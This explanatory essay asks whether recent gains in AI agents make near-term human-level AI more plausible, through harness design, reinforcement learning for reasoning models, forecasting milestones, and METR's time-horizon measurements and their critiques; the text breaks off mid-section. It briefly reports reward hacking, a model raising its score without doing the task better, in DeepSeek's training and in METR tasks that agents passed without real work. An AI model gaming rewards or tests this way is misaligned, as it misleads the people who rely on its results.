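# Do Recent Gains in AI Agents Make Near-Term Human-Level AI More Plausible?

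## Agents, harnesses, human-level AI and the argument that connects them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It acts through tools, receives the results and acts again until the task ends. Around 2024 and 2025, agents began to finish much longer tasks, especially in software. Some forecasters concluded that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work of a skilled person, might arrive sooner than they had thought. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how agents work and on what human-level AI would have to do.

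### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as integers, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building an answer one token at a time. Developers first train the model to predict text from an enormous collection by adjusting billions of internal numbers, and then train it further to follow instructions. On its own, the model can only produce text. It can write a command to delete a file, but another program has to run the command before the file is deleted.

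That other program is the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Many sources call it a scaffold. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Bolin traces a small request through the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools (one runs commands on the user's computer, another searches the web), rules about which folders the agent may change, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model continues this text with some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends the whole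 prompt back to the model. The model can then request another command, for example one that writes a diagram into the file, and the harness runs that too. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool request, in this case a note that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. Control then returns to the user.

The closing message ends the loop whether or not the work is good. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the agent starts again with the whole earlier exchange in its prompt. Developers often add a cruder stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds, according to *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

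Long tasks create two problems for this arrangement. First, the prompt grows with every round, and after a few hundred tool requests it may exceed the model's context window, the limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call. Codex's harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute once the prompt passes a set length, and the model then has to work from whatever the substitute preserves. Second, errors compound. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each step right and could never repair a mistake, it would complete a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would do so about 90% of the time. Real agents can notice a failed command and try something else, so these figures are too pessimistic, but a modest gain in reliability can still make much longer tasks feasible.

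In the README task, the harness provided file access, permissions and the running record, while the model chose to read the file first, produced the diagram and decided that the work was finished. Anthropic uses this division to distinguish agents from what it calls workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance. Harnesses can do much more than Codex's does here. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list long-term memory, guidance documents for particular kinds of task, calls to other models, votes among several attempts and rounds of self-critique. They also find that the same harness can help one model and hinder another, which makes it harder to credit a good result to the model alone.

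### Reasoning models and checkable tasks

A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out its intermediate steps at length before it answers or acts. The idea grew out of users' trick of adding "think step by step" to a prompt. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces the trick to a May 2022 paper and describes OpenAI's o1 as a specialised extension of it. Writing out the steps helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. Longer reasoning therefore gives the model more calculation and a place to keep intermediate results. An agent can reason this way before every action as well as before its final reply.

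Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program assigned each answer a reward by checking a maths result against the known solution or running code against test cases. The training procedure then scored each answer as (r − m) / s, where r is the answer's reward, m the group's average reward and s the standard deviation, and adjusted the model to make answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If 4 of the 16 are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the problem contributes nothing to training, so the method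 needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way without human examples of reasoning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. As training went on, the model wrote longer working and went back over its own steps more often.

All this requires a program that can grade the results. A checkable task is one whose success a program can verify quickly, such as writing code that must pass tests. Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says one advantage of this method is that it needs no human feedback. In software, tests can supply rewards during training, and an agent at work can also run them repeatedly to correct its code. Anthropic gives this second use as one reason it thinks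 coding is well suited to agents, but it still wants human reviewers to judge whether a change fits the wider system. The README diagram is not a checkable task, even though it belongs to a software project, because no test can settle whether a diagram explains a project well.

DeepSeek ran into the same limit. Its R1-Zero model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To improve on this in the full R1 model, the company used models trained to predict human preferences to score its answers to general requests. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better.

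### What would count as human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how it is defined. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of every human occupation. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, but the dates are 69 years apart. Partly for this reason, the group prefers to forecast a series of more exact milestones, three of which are useful for thinking about agents.

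The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point when a leading AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares AI alone with humans alone, so human engineers might still add something to an AC. The milestone does not require research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. A company with an AC could therefore build any experiment quickly and still depend on people to decide which were worth building.

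The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes next and adds that ability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers with no human colleagues over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. An SAR must also qualify as an AC. But AI research is a single occupation, and an unusual one because many of its results are numerical. The definition leaves out law, medicine, management and almost all other skilled desk work.

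Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, closes most of that gap. The AI Futures Project's test is whether it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The test excludes physical work and ignores whether there would be enough computing power to do all those jobs at once. TED-AI would certainly be human-level AI, but it is a higher bar, because human-level AI only has to match a skilled person. An AC or an SAR, by contrast, could exist without human-level AI. The group's model estimates general ability from ability at AI research, but the group calls that translation "very rough".

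### From the first reasoning models to 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its intermediate reasoning productively. DeepSeek published its training method in January 2025. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came out about a month later, and Fortune (2026) reported that software engineers had widely adopted it within a year. OpenAI followed with Codex, whose code repository opened in mid-April 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Many programmers date the real change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) singles out the combination of that model with the Claude Code harness. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, and the model appeared on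 7 April. By the middle of that year, the strongest models were solving roughly 95% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, up from about a third in mid-2024. The Gradient Institute, which reports both figures, cautions that such scores overstate reliability in practice, where requests are often vague and the software is large and poorly documented. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results that put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, on tasks with verifiable answers. Lifland and colleagues report that by November the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate.

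### The argument

The inference from this history to human-level AI has four premises.

1. Agent capability rose unusually fast.
2. The rise belongs to AI systems and is not an artefact of measurement or of tuned harnesses.
3. The rise extends to the work that human-level AI would have to do.
4. The causes of the rise will persist.

Therefore, near-term human-level AI is more probable than was thought.

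The word "unusually" is important in (1) because anyone who expected agents to improve at the old rate had already allowed for that improvement, so only a departure from that rate is news. The usual measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Programmers' impressions are a less certain guide. Fowler quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models of November 2025 got incrementally better "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". If Willison is right, a fairly small change in the models led to a large change in what people could do with agents, and one can accept all the enthusiastic testimony while doubting that capability itself jumped.

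As for (2), a harness that helps with many kinds of work makes the whole system more capable, and an employer deciding what to delegate has no reason to care which component did the job. But a harness fitted closely to one benchmark may raise the score there without improving performance elsewhere. If the measured rise consisted mostly of gains like that, the argument would fail at (2), even if its other premises were true.

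Claim (3) has to cover the whole distance between an AC and TED-AI. Code can be tested, and the results can be used both to reward agents in training and to correct their mistakes as they work. Much of what lawyers, managers and scientists do provides neither kind of feedback, at least not quickly. Agents might therefore become excellent programmers but improve slowly at everything else. However, automated programmers and researchers could speed up AI research, which might then produce the broader abilities. Someone who relies on this indirect route can accept a weaker version of (3) today, but must also assume something about how much automation would speed up research.

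If (4) is false, the argument is weaker but still has some force. Suppose the rise came from a change that companies could make only once, such as the first large investments in reinforcement learning. Agents would keep their gains and then improve at the old pace, so human-level AI would come somewhat earlier than expected, but by much less than if the faster pace continued. Lifland and colleagues assume (4) when they extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and find that an SAR probably arrives by the end of 2027. An SAR is an automated AI researcher, so their calculation doesn't cover the remaining step to human-level AI.

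The argument concludes only that human-level AI is more likely to arrive soon than it seemed before. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance that it arrives within five years from 2% to 6% has accepted the argument in full and still thinks the event unlikely. The conclusion also holds only if other evidence stays the same. In December 2025, after a year of rapid gains in agentic coding, the AI Futures Project put its median date for full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had, mainly because it had corrected its assumptions about how much AI would speed up AI research before then.

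## How an agent's time horizon is measured, and how far to trust it

Most of the evidence that agents improved unusually fast comes from a single graph, which plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. METR first published it in March 2025 and added new models as they came out. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to results on a few hundred tasks, so the estimate depends on which tasks METR chose, which people it timed and what kind of curve it fitted.

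### Timing people and testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts by measuring how long each task takes people. Each task has written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the answer. METR times software engineers and other specialists, who know the field but have no special knowledge of the task, as they attempt it. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no valid timing, a researcher or an outside expert estimates the length.

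Agents attempt the same tasks, typically eight times each, and the scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR supplies the harness, so the result describes the model and harness together. METR summarises each agent's record with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The formula, which Barry explains in an analysis for METR (2026), simplifies to:

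p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the agent's actual passes and fails most probable. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and p is one half, whatever the slope. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by the same number, whether the task grows from one hour to two or from ten to twenty.

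Rearranging the same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p: h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, the term in brackets equals 1/4. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, an agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours would complete about 80% of 1-hour tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the agent would also complete about 20% of 25-hour tasks, which are five times as long as its 50% horizon.

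The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different curve in 2025, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that the task would take a person. This is a continuous version of errors compounding at each step. The probability of success is p = (1/2)^(t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For the 5-hour agent, the 80% horizon would be roughly 1 hour 37 minutes. Both curves give this agent a 50% chance of success at 5 hours, but they differ greatly on long tasks.

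| Task length for a skilled person | Success, logistic curve | Success, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 25 hours | 20% | 3% |

METR's data do not clearly favour either shape. Barry tried a more general version of the constant-rate model, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task, and it predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve did. On METR's own curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon looks well below Ord's one-third for recent agents. By Barry's figures, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours.

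Part of that gap comes from the curve-fitting method. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few stray failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% earlier and 50% later. Barry demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

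### What a horizon does not mean

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, gives time horizons in human hours, meaning the time tasks take people. The agent's running time does not enter the calculation, and an agent could run for a day and still fail at a one-hour task. Many people misread the time horizon as how long an agent can work on its own. Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, corrects this in a note for METR (2026) and adds that agents that succeed are usually much faster than people.

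An employer also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula gives the 5-hour agent a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half, but METR's data cannot support that figure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

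### Three task suites

The first suite had 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six were single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote these so that it could score models from before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between formats, with only examples to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip. On this suite, the best agent of early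 2025, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

Agents soon became too capable for the original task suite. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing or because agents could score well without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Good timings of long tasks take many hours of human work. Having two people attempt each of fifty 30-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original study.

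METR re-scored 14 models on the new suite. The table shows some of the results, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
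| Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

GPT-5's measured horizon grew by more than an hour between the two columns mainly because METR had changed the tasks and some of their assigned lengths, not because the model had improved. A change of testing software accounts for a smaller part of the revisions. Estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, which made the graph steeper.

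By spring 2026, the best agents were close to the limit of this suite too, and METR stopped adding to the graph after Claude Mythos in May. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a harder suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its checkable tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes the additions as tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, plus more open-ended work that calls for judgment. Given what happened to GPT-5, the whole difference between these 27 hours and the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 should not be treated as progress.

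### The width of the error bars

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. It randomly draws groups of similar tasks from the suite, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. For Opus 4.5, on Time Horizon 1.1, the range runs from just under 3 hours to just over 12. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours and a range of 5.3 to 66.

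The upper figure is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. METR needs tasks that an agent fails about half the time to locate its 50% point, and Opus 4.6 passed too many of the long ones. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. Kwa likewise had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the ranges suggest, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's estimate. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

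A few tasks can change these estimates substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry excluded the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the change was 5 to 10%. Four RE-Bench problems accounted for nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem.

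The choice of curve matters less. Barry tried about a dozen reasonable alternatives, and for recent models they lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR also found a mistake in its own calculation, a leftover term that flattened every curve. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. These changes mostly stay within the published ranges, but they tend to lower the 50% figure for the newest models.

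### Errors in the human times

The published ranges don't account for error in the task lengths, each of which may rest on timings of two or three people or on an informed guess. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry does not trust the figure much and cannot rule out a correction anywhere between zero and 60%.

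A reanalysis from late November 2026 suggests a correction in the opposite direction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and also counted the attempts in which people failed. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them more than six, but METR's averages include only successes. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa had expected that counting them would raise horizons, but defended leaving them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Barry's correction and this one might roughly cancel out, though no one has yet combined them.

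Random error in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Systematic error is more serious. ErnestScribbler finds that if the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 320 minutes could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.3 hours, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

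In the original study, METR compared times on real changes to its own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 5-hour horizon measured against contractors would be between 17 minutes and an hour measured against maintainers. The choice of people matters for the Automated Coder milestone because it compares AI with engineers at a leading AI company, who know their own code well.

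The measured rate of progress is much more reliable than the measured level. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they double. An error that grows with task length would affect it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the measured lengths of the long tasks would be too short and the doubling time would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, has a related worry that a consistent bias in the guessed lengths of tasks, which include most of the long ones, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

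### Objections to the graph

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but that elsewhere the relationship was close to METR's straight line. An increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on the graph.

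This problem mostly affects the horizons of GPT-4-era models. For the strongest agents, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match METR's, and across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well. They also calculated an ability score for each model that does not have to be expressed in minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). So the graph seems to show the models' relative ability on this suite quite accurately, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

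Human time can be a poor predictor of AI success on other kinds of task. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between the two in video understanding. Kwa adds that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should reflect the hours of work involved, and Kwa does not know why it didn't predict success.

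Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argues that METR overstates the 80% horizon roughly tenfold. Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, and Moss contends that the hard ones lower an agent's horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Barry's alternative curves raised the 80% horizon, but none of them allowed for this variation. Nguyen and Fithian's second model does allow for it, and averaging over it still gives nearly the same success curves as METR's for the strongest agents, which makes a tenfold error hard to believe for those agents. Even Moss thinks the correction would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

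Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, January 2026) raises a broader objection, to the way people share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's defenders often answer that other benchmarks show similar trends. Witkin replies, in a comment on Transformer's site, that those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train hard for them too. If the benchmarks share a bias, their similar trends do not confirm one another.

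In a note for METR, Kwa concedes much of this. AI companies can train on any task that a program can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks will overstate agents' abilities unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which Kwa admits is hard to achieve. Kwa replies that moderate errors in the guessed times have little effect on the long-run slope, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but their performance on both had improved at a similar rate. This is a fair answer to the charge that agents have improved only on tidy problems, though even the messiest tasks in an automatically scored suite are tidier than many real jobs.

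*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's numbers are too low. It points out that people fail at long tasks too, and proposes measuring the longest task at which an agent is more reliable than a person. Horizons measured this way grow much faster and reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. The comparison is reasonable in principle, because a human-level agent should not have to meet a standard that humans miss, but it needs an accurate human failure rate. If METR's paid participants often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, as Kwa says, using their results would understate human ability and exaggerate the agents' lead.

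*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the graph with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons it uses are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These horizons are extrapolated from METR's results using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. This method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is easy to confuse with the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November. The ratios therefore include any error in the extrapolation as well as the difference between benchmark tasks and company work.

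Finally, it is unclear what a much longer time horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could carry out a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or that it could do the whole job alone. Kwa thinks this question has no right answer, because METR's suite had no tasks in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges.

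## Did agent capability jump in 2024–2025, or did steady progress speed up?

Time horizons were growing quickly long before most people had heard of AI agents, so premise (1) depends on whether they began to grow faster. By most measures they did, around when the first reasoning models came out. The evidence for a lasting speedup is stronger than for a single leap. The change programmers noticed in November 2025 was probably a moderate improvement that made agents reliable enough to be worth using.

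### Three meanings of "jump"

METR's graph has a logarithmic scale, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. A level shift, which is a one-off rise after which growth returns to its old rate, would break that line into two parallel pieces. A slope change, which is a lasting change in the growth rate, would bend it. A threshold effect, in which a small gain in capability makes a large difference to usefulness, would not change the line. It would appear in people's behaviour, for example in how much work they hand to agents and how much of the result they throw away.

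A one-time jump in capability and a lasting increase in the rate of progress are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the best horizon is 10 minutes and has been doubling every seven months.

| Months later | Old trend | Level shift (one extra doubling at the start) | Slope change (doubling every 3.5 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| 7 | 20 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| 14 | 40 min | 1 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min |
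| 21 | 1 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min | 10 h 40 min |

Seven months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the level shift and the slope change give the same time horizon. After 14 months they differ by a factor of two, but METR considers that each of its estimates could be off by about that much in either direction. Anyone looking at the graph in 2025 therefore had little chance of telling them apart.

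### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most systematic test so far. It uses four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and scores on WeirdML V2. Epoch built the mathematics index from several benchmarks, using a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that a right answer to a hard question counts for more. In WeirdML V2, models have five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and cannot use outside tools.

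Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the fitting procedure determines the other numbers.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One constant rate throughout |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own level and rate |
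| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one break | The rate may change once, at a date the procedure picks |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate rises, and p determines how sharply |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
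| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at a fixed date |

For METR's measure, y is already a logarithm, so a straight line means the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. The exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Curves with more adjustable parameters usually fit past data better, even if they are wrong, so Epoch tested each curve on data left out of the fit. It fitted the curve to results before a cut-off date, predicted the later ones, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the six months after each cut-off, a period it chose in advance. The main conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data. One of these interpolated daily scores between record-setting models, because companies that release models more often could otherwise appear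 to be progressing faster.

On the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, progress since 2023 was faster than a single straight line would allow. Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. The scores of reasoning models started higher and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. However, the label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, and Epoch's test cannot separate their effects.

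On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted the results best. Epoch suggests that recent training did not focus on work under WeirdML's tight limits. If so, the acceleration is real but narrower than the other three measures imply. Those measures consist mostly of checkable tasks in programming and mathematics. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

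Several of the other upward-bending curves did almost as well as the reasoning split. Epoch tested each top-performing curve by dropping one observation at a time, or a block of days, and checking whether another curve then did better. On each measure, more than one curve could still be the best, because different kinds of acceleration look much the same over a few years. Suppose a horizon doubles twice a year for 18 months and then four times a year for another 18. A quadratic curve drawn through the start, middle and end of that period never differs from the true horizon by more than about 30%, which is well within METR's margin of error. One year after the period ends, the quadratic gives a horizon about three times too long, and after three years it is 512 times too long. Epoch's study is therefore good evidence that progress accelerated, but it can't show whether the new rate is constant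 or still rising.

### METR's doubling times

METR has published doubling times for its first two task suites. The table lists them in days, with confidence intervals where METR reported them.

| Models released since | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

These differences in doubling time compound, so over a year a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

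Starting the fit later shortens the doubling time on both suites. On the first suite, it falls from 196 days to 109 even though the tasks stay the same, so METR's change of tasks cannot explain the whole acceleration. The 196-day figure is an average over the whole period, including the fast years, rather than the pace before the acceleration. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025 up to that point. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would already have taken agents to 8-hour horizons, but noted that no "very large jumps" had occurred. That counts against a big jump in the first half of 2025, though not against a faster trend.

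Changing the tasks has a smaller effect, about 20%, but it can affect whether the acceleration seems to be more than noise. For models since 2023, the interval on the first suite extends to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196, while the interval on Time Horizon 1.1 ends at 161 and excludes it. METR believes that its new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The 2019 figure is the same for both suites partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and used their first-suite results in both fits. Even so, the combined line was slightly less straight than the original.

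When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found an even faster rate, with a doubling time of under three months. They suspect that part of the difference arises because the benchmark's estimates of human completion time leave out the time a programmer needs to become familiar with the software. Suppose this takes an hour, and two repairs then take 5 minutes and 2 hours. The second task is less than three times as long as the first if that hour is counted, but 24 times as long if it is left out, so leaving it out makes an agent that progresses from the first task to the second appear to have advanced much further.

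*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) measured horizons on an online collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the best 50% horizon rose from about 5 minutes, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 4.3 hours, for GPT-5.4. A fit to seven record-setting models gave a doubling time of roughly 75 days. Puzzles with definite answers resemble the material companies use for reinforcement learning, so this pace is probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

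In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. This is close to the first suite's estimate for progress since 2024 and longer than the estimate from Time Horizon 1.1. But METR had changed the tasks again, so the longer doubling time does not show that progress slowed in 2026. The new estimate does suggest that the faster pace was more than a brief spurt, because after a one-time jump in capability, the doubling time would have drifted back towards seven months.

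### The case against a sharp break

METR fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 trend line to only 11 models, each of which set a record when it came out, and the first suite's line to 17. With so few models, the choice of starting model matters a great deal. On Time Horizon 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes that November, which implies a doubling every 113 days. Starting from o3 instead, which came out in April with a horizon of 121 minutes, gives a doubling every 158 days.

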